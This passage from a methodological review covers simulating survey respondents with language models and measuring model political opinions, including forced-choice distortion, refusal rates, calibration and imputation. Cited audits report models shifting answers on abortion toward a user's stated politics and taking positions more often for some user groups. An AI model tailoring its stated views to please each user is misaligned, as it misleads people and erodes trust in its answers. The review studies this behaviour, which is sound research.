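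The next step is to check which respondents give the least stable answers. If the simulation resembles the panels that Freeder and colleagues analysed, respondents who know little about the issue should give less stable answers. Party loyalty is a poor proxy for knowledge. In the ten-day panel, reliability was 0.75 among independents and 0.65 among strong partisans, whereas one would expect the reverse if independents more often lacked opinions.

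But if Achen is right that vague questions cause the instability, random outputs represent mistakes, and there are few nonattitudes for them to imitate. Each simulated respondent, well informed or not, should clearly favour one side and only occasionally give the other answer. A nearly 50–50 split for a particular person would usually be a fault.

How to treat repeated answers also depends on which account is right. Taking each respondent's most common answer over 20 repetitions removes the errors and recovers the opinion if Achen is right, but if Converse is right, it assigns an opinion to every respondent who has none and answers at random.

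Zaller and Feldman's account falls between the two. Varying output is a fair imitation of someone with conflicting considerations, but it shouldn't count as a nonattitude, because that person has plenty of relevant thoughts. The variation should also depend on context, such as question order, which would have no effect on purely random output. Kutzner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated their satisfaction with life in general and with one part of it, and the correlation between the two ratings was 0.32 in one order and 0.67 in the other.

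Models respond to context, but too strongly. Bang and colleagues simulated an experiment in which people read a short news-style text, for example about crime or terrorism, before rating government spending. Real people's answers about spending on the text's topic moved by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The answers of simulated respondents with plain descriptions moved by 0.64 with Qwen and 0.45 with Gemma. Qwen's pattern of effects across topics closely resembled the human one, so its responses were not arbitrary.

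An even split in a model's answers may also reflect disagreement among the people who fit a description. If retired nurses are firmly and evenly divided on a harbour charge, repeated sampling from a well-calibrated model would make each nurse seem to answer at random. Researchers can test for this by adding facts to the prompt that should settle the matter, such as that the nurse's brother owns a cargo firm. If the answers become steady, the model was probably missing information about the person. If they stay evenly split even when the prompt states the nurse's view outright, the cause is more likely the model or the way the researcher reads its answers.

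## Judging whether forced answers distort a model's measured opinions

When a model playing a nurse answers "don't know", a researcher can compare that answer with those of real nurses. A model that answers for itself has no human counterpart, and if it declines to take sides, there is nothing to score. Many researchers therefore tell the model to pick an option, and they report its choice as the model's political opinion.

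Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) make the main case against this practice in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They looked at studies that used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". People answer on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test then places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

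By February 2024, twelve articles had given this test to language models. Ten used prompts meant to make the model choose one of the four answers, and some presented this as a way to bring out its true leanings. The other two let the models write freely, but software then sorted each reply into "agree" or "disagree". Only three of the twelve tested robustness in any way beyond repeating the same prompts.

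### What happened without the instruction

Röttger and colleagues gave the test to ten models, listing the four options without telling them to choose one. Two versions of Mistral 7B picked an option for 76 and 71 percent of the propositions, and three versions of Llama 2 picked one for between 6.5 and 45 percent. Three of the four GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions never picked an option, and the fourth picked one for a single proposition.

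The researchers then read 100 of the replies that contained no valid answer. Of these, 95 included a disclaimer that the model could not hold an opinion. But 22 of the 100 still leaned one way, giving arguments for only one side. Another 63 gave arguments for both sides, and 6 were refusals to engage.

Next, the researchers added instructions of increasing force. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the strongest warned that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 81 percent of the time, while GPT-4 gave almost none, whatever the instruction. Llama 2 complied with the plain instructions but stopped answering when they included threats. Although this comparison measures whether models answer rather than which side they take, it means that the wording of the instruction affects which models and propositions end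 up in the results.

The wording of the question did change which side the models took. Röttger and colleagues kept one forcing phrase constant and worded the question in ten ways, asking for the model's "opinion", "view", "thoughts" and so on. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its thoughts and disagreed when asked for its view. It contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral on 14. Each model's overall position moved by about three points on the compass, more than the distance the test's website put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

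Finally, the two models wrote blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about each proposition. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in the longer text. No proposition changed in the other direction, so a general tendency to agree or to disagree may explain more of the difference than any change in ideology. The writing prompts also told the models to take a clear stance, so both formats forced an answer, although the comparison is often taken as evidence about forcing.

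### What newer models do

Those models date from 2023. Current ones still often decline to give an opinion, though they rarely decline to help with a political task.

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) used scripted users who asked six systems "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models classified the replies, and a reply that described both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) counted how often models declined to help with political requests, and *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) did the same for 146,350 pieces of writing on issues in the Swedish election.

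| Percent of replies counted as refusals | Own view on abortion, nothing known about the user | Help with political requests | Writing on Swedish election issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Claude | 100 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Grok | 98 | 10 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek | 100 | 7 | 2.9 |

The model versions and the definitions of a refusal differ somewhat between the columns, but the gap between the first column and the others is too large to come from definitions alone. A model that never gives its own view on abortion may well write an essay for one side when asked.

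How often a model refuses also depends on how the user raises the subject. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8 percent of conversations when a user asked for its opinion directly, but in no more than 1 percent when the user argued with it.

### How far forcing can move a result

Suppose a model answers the same question many times without being forced. It agrees in 20 percent of runs, disagrees in 10 percent and declines in 70 percent. If *a* is the share of runs that agree freely, *n* the share that decline, and *q* the share of those declining runs that turn into agreement under a forced choice, then:

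Forced agreement = a + n × q = 0.20 + 0.70 × q

| What the declining runs turn into | Agree (percent) | Disagree (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| All disagreement | 20 | 80 |
| An even split | 55 | 45 |
| The same split as the free answers | 67 | 33 |
| All agreement | 90 | 10 |

The same model could therefore appear strongly for or strongly against the proposition. The range is 70 points wide because 70% of runs declined to answer. One side is certain to have a majority only if more than half of all runs choose it without being forced.

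A researcher who has both free and forced results can calculate *q*. If 76 percent of the forced runs agree, *q* is (0.76 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.8, and 56 of the 76 points come from runs in which the model would otherwise have declined. This assumes that forcing an answer doesn't change the other runs. The subtraction for floaters in human surveys relied on the same assumption.

Timoneda applied similar bounds to real data, randomly varying the user's politics in five steps from strongly conservative to strongly liberal and measuring how far each system's answers on abortion moved towards the user on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-5.5 moved by 0.79 points per step. Filling in its few missing answers with the most extreme values gives a range of 0.32 to 1.08, so GPT-5.5 adapted to the user. DeepSeek appeared to adapt almost twice as much, at 1.53 points per step, but it took no position in 76 percent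 of its answers, and its range runs from −2.04 to 2.76. Gemma never took a position, and its range of −3 to 3 is as wide as the scale allows.

These bounds are deliberately pessimistic. Timoneda also used a method that assumes only that changing the user's politics makes a system either more willing to answer or less willing, never a mix of the two. Under that assumption, DeepSeek's result on abortion holds but Claude's doesn't. How much a forced or partial result can be trusted depends on what we assume about the missing answers.

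### When the instrument changes

A larger group of studies finds that a model's apparent opinions change with how they are measured. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates. Nine leading models also voted on 48 Swiss referenda after reading a summary from the government's booklet.

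Models agreed most with the left on the questionnaire, but on the referenda most models agreed most with the centre. Across the eight models in the final comparison, the correlation between how far right a party stands and how much the model agreed with it averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referenda. From the questionnaire to the referenda, agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 points and agreement with the centre-right FDP by only 6. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict its votes on the referenda.

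This is good evidence against calling a model left-wing on the basis of one questionnaire. It is much weaker evidence about whether forcing answers distorts a model's measured opinions, because both instruments required an answer. The questionnaire had four options and no midpoint, and the ballot had only yes and no. Both results leave out models that declined too often, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 84 percent of the questionnaire and 98 percent of the referenda in the main German version.

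Part of the shift may come from a bias towards answering "no". Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 referenda, and it rejected progressive and conservative proposals at nearly the same rate. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that votes no on most proposals will agree with them less, even if it is no more conservative. Other work has found such a bias. When *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* changed English questions from lettered options to yes and no, answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models judged 39.9 percent of texts to be positive on a continuous scale but only 24.6 percent when they had to choose between two categories. This bias can't fully explain the Swiss results, though, because only Grok and Mistral differed clearly from an even split of yes and no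 votes.

Answer length also affects the opinions measured. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared what five small open models chose in everyday dilemmas with the arguments they put first in longer replies. The values behind the short choices correlated only weakly with those behind the long replies. Choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks, which would weaken the correlation even if a model's values were stable. But replies with five arguments also matched poorly with replies of ten or twenty, where the task was the same.

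### When only the neutral option changes

To isolate the effect of forcing an answer, a study has to ask the same question with and without an option not to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) did this to test a claim by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The paper asked GPT-4o which of two people from different countries it would save. On a four-point scale that ruled out a tie, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. When the paper added a fifth option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

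In the formula above, *n* was 100 percent, so the forced ranking consists entirely of answers the model wouldn't have given freely. The ranking may still help predict what GPT-4o does when a task doesn't allow a tie. It doesn't support the claim that the model rejects equality, because equality was the only answer the forced scale left out.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2026) found that forcing models to choose can both add noise and produce useful answers. They had 24 models compare abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then choose between two actions in concrete dilemmas. They ranked 16 values from each set of choices. When models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" about the abstract values, they did so 48 to 100 percent of the time. Leaving those answers out brought the ranking from the abstract comparisons closer to the ranking from the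 forced choices in the dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to 0.7.

So some of the forced answers about abstract values were noise. But the forced choices in the dilemmas can't have been only noise, because they matched the preferences that the models volunteered. When the models could also abstain in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below, largely because many models then took a side too rarely to produce a reliable ranking.

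The main evidence that a neutral option makes little difference comes from *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, which added "Prefer not to answer" to forced choices, such as between a man and a woman. But its gender results don't support the conclusion that the option rarely changes the measured bias by more than 5 points. The bias changed by 5 points or more in 23 of the 50 comparisons, which covered ten models on five tests.

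Most of the changes occurred where models abstained most. On two of the tests, models usually chose the neutral option, and the bias changed by at least 5 points in 15 of 20 comparisons. On the other three, where abstention was usually much rarer, the bias changed that much in 8 of 30. The largest change was in a test of which group a model favours for an advantage. Llama 3.1 70B's preference for one gender fell from 77 to 33 points once it could abstain, which it did 92 percent of the time. This pattern is roughly what the bounds imply, because forcing answers can change a result only a little when few answers are missing.

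The measured bias also depends on whether it is calculated over all answers or only those that take a side. On one test, a model's bias fell from 24 points to 8 among the answers that still took a side. But the model took a side in only 0.5 percent of its answers, so its bias across all answers can't have exceeded half a point. The 8-point figure is useful for judging whether prejudice remains in the rare answers that take a side, but someone deciding whether to use the model where it can decline to answer would also want the half-point limit.

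### Evidence for a leaning that persists

Models often seem to favor one option even when they claim not to, which makes their forced answers harder to dismiss as random. In the same study, models sometimes stated that they were choosing at random between two people. The researchers swapped the order of the options and checked whether the model still chose the same person. Random choices would match half the time, but in 45 of 50 comparisons, the choices matched more than 55 percent of the time.

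Models' political biases also point in a consistent direction across different tests, according to a finding by David Rozado that Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) cite in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*. Barmettler summarises Rozado's work as showing a leftward position across 15 tests and 24 models. Barmettler also cites another study in which the choice of model explained over 90 percent of the variation in results and the phrasing under 2 percent.

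That seems to contradict Röttger and colleagues, but their two models also stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten wordings. A score that averages 62 propositions can stay fairly steady while the answers to many single propositions flip, just as averaging several survey questions makes people's answers look steadier. So the finding that a model leans left when it has to answer can be sound even where the finding that it supports higher taxes isn't.

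Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, based on 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. Individual answers to subjective questions often changed, but each model's answers varied around a stable centre, which differed between models.

Using this as a defence of forced answers has two problems. First, if the tests all demand an answer, as most of the compass studies did, their agreement can't show what a model does when it is free to decline. Second, a stable bias isn't necessarily a political opinion, since a model can consistently favour "no" or the first answer letter. The leaning can also depend on the role the model is given. When Bernardelle and colleagues had seven open models take the compass test as 200,000 characters, the positions of the larger models covered up to 49 percent of the compass.

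### Why a high abstention rate doesn't show neutrality

Some scoring methods automatically treat a model that usually declines to answer as neutral. Barmettler gave unreadable questionnaire answers the neutral midpoint, though the main result held with other values too. In the example with 20 percent agreement, 10 percent disagreement and 70 percent declined, counting each declined run as half an agreement gives a score of 55 percent, which is close to neutral. A model that always answered and agreed 55 percent of the time would get the same score.

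Timoneda shows that scoring refusals at the midpoint can conceal large differences in a model's answers. Scored this way, DeepSeek looked moderate on abortion. But when it did take a position, its average answer ranged from 0.1 (illegal in nearly all cases) for strongly conservative users to 8.2 for users on the liberal side.

A model can also take positions more often with one group of users than with others. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. A single refusal rate for all users would have hidden this difference. Claude's positions with strongly conservative users were moderate on average, so the groups differed mainly in how often it took a position.

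An explicit "neutral" answer is not always centrist either. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 38 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool for comparing parties, with "Neutral" as an option. One model chose it 21 times in German and never in English. The tool gives a neutral answer half a point if a party took a side and a full point if the party was also neutral, so a model that always answered "Neutral" would most closely match whichever party had taken the fewest positions, wherever that party stood politically.

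### A trained policy or a missing opinion

A model probably has enough material to answer a question about abortion, unlike a person with a nonattitude, because abortion is one of the most widely debated subjects in its training text. People say "don't know" most often about obscure subjects, whereas the models in Timoneda's audit declined most often on contested ones. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems took a firm position regardless of who asked.

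Timoneda included a question about pineapple on pizza to test whether the systems could take sides at all. Claude and Grok almost never gave a view on abortion to a user they knew nothing about, but they gave one on pizza 97 and 100 percent of the time. Timoneda concludes that the systems avoid taking political sides because of a policy, not because they are unable to. The evidence is strong for Claude and Grok but less clear for DeepSeek, Gemma and Mistral, which declined to give a view on pizza about 90 percent of the time when the user had not first stated a preference. All three took sides more often when the user had stated one, although Mistral still declined in more than half of all its pizza conversations.

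The policy comes from developers, who write rules on political questions, train models to follow them, and sometimes add further instructions or filters afterwards. Under OpenAI's published rules, for example, models should not have a political agenda, but they also should not treat any topic as off limits. The sentence "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" is therefore poor evidence of what a model would answer without that training.

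But a model that declines to answer as a policy may have a firm leaning or none at all. Checking whether its forced answers stay the same when the wording changes helps to distinguish the two. On propositions where GPT-3.5 always took the same side, the instruction to answer may have exposed a consistent tendency. On the 23 propositions where it contradicted itself, there was no opinion to expose, and its answers resemble the unstable ones that Converse took as a sign of nonattitudes. The resemblance is limited, since a person may waver because of something they remembered that day, while GPT-3.5 was run at a temperature of zero and only the wording changed.

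### Questions on which the public has no view

Developers face a harder choice on subjects like the invented harbour fee, where half the public has no opinion. An evaluation that rewards agreement with public opinion would favour a model that backs the fee 60 percent of the time, or 55 percent if the benchmark includes people's guesses. It isn't clear that an assistant should behave this way, since someone who asks about harbour fees probably wants to learn how they work.

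Copying the public's don't-know rate would be no better for an assistant. It makes sense for a simulated respondent, but an assistant that replied "no opinion" to half its users would be useless to them.

Timoneda describes three options for developers, each with a drawback. If the system takes a side, people can quote the answer as the company's position. If it agrees with whoever is asking, it tells different users different things. If it declines, it is less helpful. Taking a side on an obscure issue carries a further risk, because people who are unsure of their views are easier to persuade. A model that gave millions of such people the same answer could help create the public opinion that a later evaluation uses as its benchmark.

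There is an argument for having a model explain the main considerations on each side and say where the evidence is strong, instead of choosing a side or refusing. Many audits would count such a reply as a refusal or drop it as invalid. A developer trying to improve a model's score on a forced-choice test might therefore train it away from the behaviour the developer wants.

### A test with three arms

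The most direct way to test whether forcing an answer distorts a result is to ask the model the same questions in three ways. In the free arm, the model gets the question in ordinary language, with no list of answers. In the optional arm, it gets the substantive options, a middle option and a separate option to decline. In the forced arm, it gets only the substantive options and an instruction to choose one.

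*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) compared unforced, semi-forced and forced prompts. Models asked to judge whether texts were offensive tended to refuse most when the prompt didn't force an answer, with rates of up to 74 percent. On a task about logical relations between sentences, the type of prompt made almost no difference. Researchers should therefore test all three types on their own study's questions rather than rely on a refusal rate from another task.

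The middle option and the option to decline need to be separate, as in human surveys. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) makes the same point about tests of models. The free arm is a useful check on the optional arm, because listing an option such as "Unknown" can itself cause abstention.

Each arm should use the same set of wordings, ideally ten or so. Half of them should reverse the proposition, so that a general tendency to answer "no" doesn't look like a political position. The order of the options should also vary. Forty runs of each of ten wordings give 400 answers per arm, roughly enough to tell 50 percent from 60 percent if the runs are independent. Answers to the same wording tend to be similar, so adding wordings is usually better than adding runs.

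Retrying prompts can make abstention almost disappear from the results. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) resent prompts that got no usable answer up to five more times, but reported refusal rates from the first attempt. If a model declines 70 percent of the time and attempts are independent, only 0.7⁶, or 12 percent, of prompts would still lack an answer after six attempts, so reporting only the final rate would badly understate how often the model declines.

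The report should also state how it counts refusals. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8 percent of conversations, but it refused all three versions of the user on 7.9 percent of topics.

An invented result for the harbour fee shows what to publish:

| Arm | Favour (percent) | Oppose (percent) | Both sides or middle option (percent) | Declines (percent) | Lowest and highest share in favour, by wording |
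|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 20 | 10 | 50 | 20 | 12–27 |
| Optional | 15 | 8 | 47 | 30 | 6–24 |
| Forced | 76 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 41–93 |

In the full table, the model takes no side in 70 percent of free answers, and under a forced choice some wordings produce a majority against the fee. It is fair to conclude that the model usually takes no position and has no stable one when forced to choose. A study with only the forced arm would report that the model supports the fee by three to one. If forced support had stayed between 70 and 82 percent for every wording, it would be fair to conclude that the model usually takes no position but consistently favours the fee when it has to choose.

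## Correcting a simulation and reporting what it cannot say

When simulated respondents say "don't know" too rarely, a researcher can change the simulation or correct its results afterwards. The main options differ in what they change and how much human data they need.

| Repair | What it changes | Human data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-part simulation | How many simulated people have an opinion | A small pilot, or a published don't-know rate |
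| Latent predispositions | How much people with the same profile differ | Published totals, ideally broken down by party |
| Fine-tuning | The model | Many answers to earlier questions |
| Statistical correction | The final estimate | About 100 answers to the same question |

### A two-part simulation with a human pilot

The two-step prompt described earlier, which is still untested, asks whether each simulated person has an opinion and, if so, which one. The first step will probably give too many of them an opinion, but researchers can correct this with a small pilot survey of real people.

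Suppose the polling firm puts the simulation's own filter question to 200 randomly chosen adults, and 100 say they have an opinion on the harbour fee. The margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.069

The opinion-holding rate is therefore 50 percent, give or take 7 points. Halving that margin would take 800 people.

The model, however, gives people near the port a 95 percent chance of having an opinion and everyone else an 80 percent chance. A quarter of the public lives near the port, so the simulated rate is 84 percent. Multiplying both figures by 50/84 would bring the overall rate down to 50 percent, with 57 percent near the port and 48 percent elsewhere. Subtracting 1.75 from both on the log-odds scale, where a probability *h* becomes log [*h* / (1 − *h*)], would also bring the overall rate to 50 percent, but with 77 percent near the port and 41 percent elsewhere.

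If 75 percent of people with an opinion near the port favour the change, and 50 percent of those elsewhere do, both methods put total support at 29 or 30 percent, down from 48 percent before the correction. But they give different estimates of who has an opinion. The pilot can help choose between them, because it includes about 50 people from near the port, enough to estimate the share of them who have an opinion to within 12 to 14 percentage points.

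The pilot on its own would put total support at 30 percent, with a margin of error of 6.4 points. If the model is right that 60 percent of those with an opinion are in favour, combining the two reduces the margin to 0.6 times the 6.9-point margin on the share with an opinion, or about 4 points. But only 100 people in the pilot have an opinion, so it can check the model's split only to within about 10 points. Each point of error in the split moves total support by half a point, so an undetected error of 9 points would move it by 4.5 points, which is more than the roughly 2 points that the combination takes off the margin.

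### Giving simulated people lasting differences

The second repair addresses simulated people's tendency to hold opinions that are too consistent with one another. The usual remedies make their answers more random. Bang and colleagues instead designed Latent-Predisposition Personas to make simulated people with the same profile differ in ways that last from one question or interview to the next.

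The method adds three randomly drawn traits to each description. The first is political engagement, which is high for 25 percent of people, medium for 35 percent and low for 40 percent. The second is how important the person finds each of six values, such as tradition and security. The third is a set of issue deviations, which make the person more liberal or more conservative on particular issues than people with the same general politics. Highly engaged people get no deviations. People with medium engagement hold about the same view as their political peers on 48 percent of issues, and those with low engagement do so on 19 percent.

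The next step, sharpening, makes each person answer more consistently. It uses the temperature formula given earlier with a value of 0.15, which raises a 60 percent chance of saying yes to 94 percent. Finally, calibration shifts the simulated answers along the scale until their totals match published ones, either for the whole public or within each party.

Random answers weaken correlations, so Bang and colleagues compared methods at the same reliability, 90 percent of the human level. The table shows the error in the correlations between answers, where lower is better.

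| Survey and model | Another human sample | Latent predispositions | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-day policy panel, Qwen | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.15 |
| Ten-day policy panel, Gemma | 1.10 | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| General Social Survey, Qwen | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| General Social Survey, Gemma | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Federal spending survey, Qwen | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Federal spending survey, Gemma | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

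The new method had the lowest error in every row, though its lead in the last was uncertain. Adding irrelevant traits such as hobbies didn't produce the same gain, so longer descriptions alone can't explain it. With Qwen, 7.4 percent of simulated answers changed sides on a retest, close to the 8.1 percent for people. With Gemma, only 0.4 percent did, so its answers were far too steady. GPT-6.1-Sol can't be sharpened because its probabilities are hidden. With that model, the method beat the others when calibrated to overall totals but lost to at least one of them when calibrated to party totals.

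None of this creates people without opinions. In one description, a strong Democrat "rarely" follows politics but is noticeably more liberal than his peers on regulating banks and noticeably more conservative on taxes. His low engagement gives him unusual but stable opinions. Bang and colleagues chose this design, following Achen's view that unstable answers mostly reflect measurement error. If Converse was even partly right, some of these simulated people should have no opinion.

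Adding "don't know" to the answer list wouldn't solve this. If a person had a 45 percent chance of favouring the fee, 25 percent of opposing it and 30 percent of saying "don't know", sharpening would cut the chance of "don't know" to 6 percent. Calibration couldn't properly restore that chance, because calibration moves answers along an ordered scale on which "don't know" has no place. Deciding first who has an opinion and using this method only for those people would make more sense, but nobody has tested the combination.

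### Fine-tuning, and the answers it leaves out

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on survey data, which can be individual answers or the answer distributions of whole groups. The SubPOP dataset, for example, contains distributions for 22 groups of Americans on 3,229 Pew questions.

Fine-tuning doesn't reliably make estimates more accurate. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested small models on three questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. With only a demographic description in the prompt, estimates were off by an average of 56 percent of the true value. Fine-tuning on earlier answers from the same survey reduced the average error to 35 percent but doubled the error on the Supreme Court question. Fine-tuning on SubPOP raised the average error to 86 percent, mainly because of a very large error on the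 diet question.

There is better evidence that models can reproduce which answers go together. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) trained one model on the answer shares for each question and another on whole questionnaires, to learn how one person's answers relate. They then generated 16 candidate questionnaires per person and reweighted them to match the first model's shares. With 1,000 people in the training data, this reduced the error in combinations of answers to 0.022, compared with 0.042 when training on single questions. The error on single questions stayed the same.

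Huang, Li and Shao's training data contained no don't-know answers. For the European Social Survey, they kept only people with valid answers to all 21 questions about values. For a survey of teachers, they required answers to all 12 questions, which excluded about 16,000 of 261,000 people. The models could also choose only from the substantive options. A model trained on these data can't learn from them who lacks an opinion.

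A researcher can keep that information by training on "don't know" as a separate answer wherever the survey offered it, and by recording the question format in the training prompt. Skipped questions and refusals need their own codes. A model trained on whole questionnaires might then learn that the same people say "don't know" to several questions, though whether it would learn this accurately is untested.

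### Correcting the estimate with a few human answers

Krsteski and colleagues' main recommendation is to spend most of the available human answers on correcting the final estimate. The researcher simulates a large sample, also simulates the few people who really answered, and calculates:

Corrected estimate = λ × average simulated answer in the large sample + average of (human answer − λ × simulated answer) among the people who answered

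The weight λ ranges from 0, where the model's answers are not used, to 1, where they are used in full. The researcher uses the human answers to estimate which value gives the least variable result.

For the harbour fee, let 1 mean that a person favours the change and 0 mean anything else, including "don't know". Suppose support is 48 percent in the large simulation, 50 percent among the simulated versions of the pilot's members, and 30 percent among the real members. With λ at 0.3:

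0.3 × 48 + (30 − 0.3 × 50) = 29.4 percent

The model's level of support hardly matters here, since most of its error cancels out. Its answers are useful because they suggest that the pilot happened to include slightly too many supporters. Repeating the calculation with 1 for "has an opinion" corrects the opinion-holding rate. Dividing the corrected support rate by this rate gives the share of supporters among people who have an opinion.

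With 100 human answers, the correction reduced the average error of every simulation method to between 3 and 5 percent. Much of this accuracy came from the human answers, since a random sample of 100 people is unbiased without any model, and the average λ was only 0.05 to 0.3, depending on the question. The model's contribution is better measured by how many extra human answers it was worth, which averaged between 1 and 7 per 100 and was 14 at best. Using the model's answers in full made the estimates less precise than using the human answers alone.

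The gain depends on how well the model predicts individuals. With a very large simulated sample and the best λ, and if ρ is the correlation between simulated and human answers:

Gain in effective sample size = 1 / (1 − ρ²) − 1

A gain of 14 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. If a simulation gives everyone an opinion, its data on who holds one don't vary, so they add no information to the human pilot.

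The error on the diet question was lowest when 20 percent of the 1,000 human answers went to fine-tuning and the rest to correction. The correction method adjusts one figure at a time and doesn't change the simulated answers. In a test on seven groups, it reduced the error for six but raised it from 4.6 to 7.3 percent for women.

The correction can't fix errors in how the human answers were coded. The question on living standards had five answers from "much better" to "much worse", followed by "not sure", and Krsteski and colleagues scored them from 1 to 6, so "not sure" counted as worse than "much worse". If 5 percent of people were unsure and the rest averaged 3, the overall average would be 3.15. A correction can estimate that average without bias, but it wouldn't be a meaningful measure of living standards.

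### Which missing answers can be filled in

Imputation, which fills in a missing answer with a prediction, makes sense only if there is an answer to predict. Someone who skips a question may have an opinion that the survey failed to record, while someone who sincerely says "don't know" may have none.

| Missing answer | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The survey didn't ask a random part of the sample | Impute |
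| The person skipped the question | Impute if similar people answered |
| The person refused | Try several assumptions, since the hidden opinion may be the reason |
| The person said "don't know" but gives a leaning when pressed | Report the leaning separately |
| The person sincerely has no opinion | Keep "don't know" as the answer |

In the harbour fee example, imputing answers for the 500 people without a view from the 60 to 40 split among the others would add 300 supporters who don't exist. If the researcher then treated all 1,000 answers as real, the margin of error for the split would shrink from 4.3 to 3 points. Filling in these answers might be justified when predicting a referendum vote, but the report should present the result as a forecast of how people would answer if they had to choose.

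In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) tested whether models are good at filling in missing survey answers. For each of 140 questions from 14 Pew surveys, they took 500 people who had answered, hid half the answers, and filled them in using different methods. They then calculated how strongly the answers were related to political ideology and checked whether the 95 percent interval contained the value from the complete data.

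The researchers compared language models with multiple imputation, a standard statistical method that fills in each missing answer several times so that the results reflect the uncertainty. Their version takes real answers from similar people. The table shows the percentage of intervals that contained the right value.

| Method | Answers missing by chance | Missing depends on ideology | Missing depends on the hidden answer |
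|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple imputation | 96 | 95 | 88 |
| gpt-oss-120b, shown 100 similar people | 91 | 88 | 88 |
| gpt-oss-120b, shown no examples | 76 | 65 | 78 |

With examples, the model's typical error was about the same as that of the statistical method, but its intervals missed the right value more often. Holtdirk and colleagues attribute this to bias in the model's estimates. When they repeated the test many times on two questions with another model, the intervals were wide enough for the random variation but often centred on the wrong value. The model also took about 15 minutes per run instead of a few seconds, and it did worse on some subjects, such as race. Holtdirk and colleagues recommend standard multiple imputation as the default. The study used only models that researchers can run on their own machines, so larger or newer models might do better.

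The study doesn't separate people who had an opinion from people who had none. In additional tests on two German election surveys and an American health survey, it treated both "don't know" answers and refusals as missing and removed them before the test. Every answer it later hid was therefore one in which someone had given a substantive response. That is a fair test for skipped questions, but it offers no evidence that a "don't know" answer conceals an opinion or that a model could guess what that opinion is.

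The last column of the table also matters when correcting a simulation with human answers. If opponents of the fee are more likely to skip the pilot's question, the human answers are biased too, and the correction will carry that bias into the final estimate.

### How wide the interval should be

If a researcher generates a million simulated answers, the usual formula will give a margin of error of almost zero, even when the model is 20 points off. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2026) avoids this false precision by limiting how many simulated answers count.

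The method needs a set of calibration questions that people have already answered. For each one, the researcher calculates an interval from the first *k* simulated answers and checks whether it contains the human result. In the simplest version, with a simulated share *p*, the interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)] × √(C / k)

The factor *C* is larger than 1 and widens the interval. As *k* grows, the interval narrows around the model's answer and misses more of the human results. The researcher stops at the largest *k* before the misses exceed a set limit. For a 95 percent interval, the limit is 2.5 percent of the calibration questions, because the human results also contain sampling error.

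Dividing *k* by *C* gives roughly the number of human respondents who would provide as much information as the model. If *k* is 50 and *C* is 2, that number is about 25. A simulated 60 percent in favour of the harbour fee would then have a margin of error of 19 points, however many answers the firm generated.

In tests on opinion questions and school maths questions, the miss rate stayed close to the target or below it. The formal guarantee is looser, at about 86 percent coverage for a nominal 95 percent interval with 231 calibration questions, the number used in each run of the opinion test. It also holds only on average across questions like those used for calibration, so if those are mostly about prominent issues, the interval may be much too narrow for a question about harbour fees.

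Such an interval doesn't account for nonattitudes unless "don't know" is an answer option. The opinion test used 385 questions with five ordered answers, scored from −1 to 1, and estimated the average score. For the harbour fee, the equivalent interval of 41 to 79 percent would describe the split between the two sides and leave out the half of the public that has no opinion.

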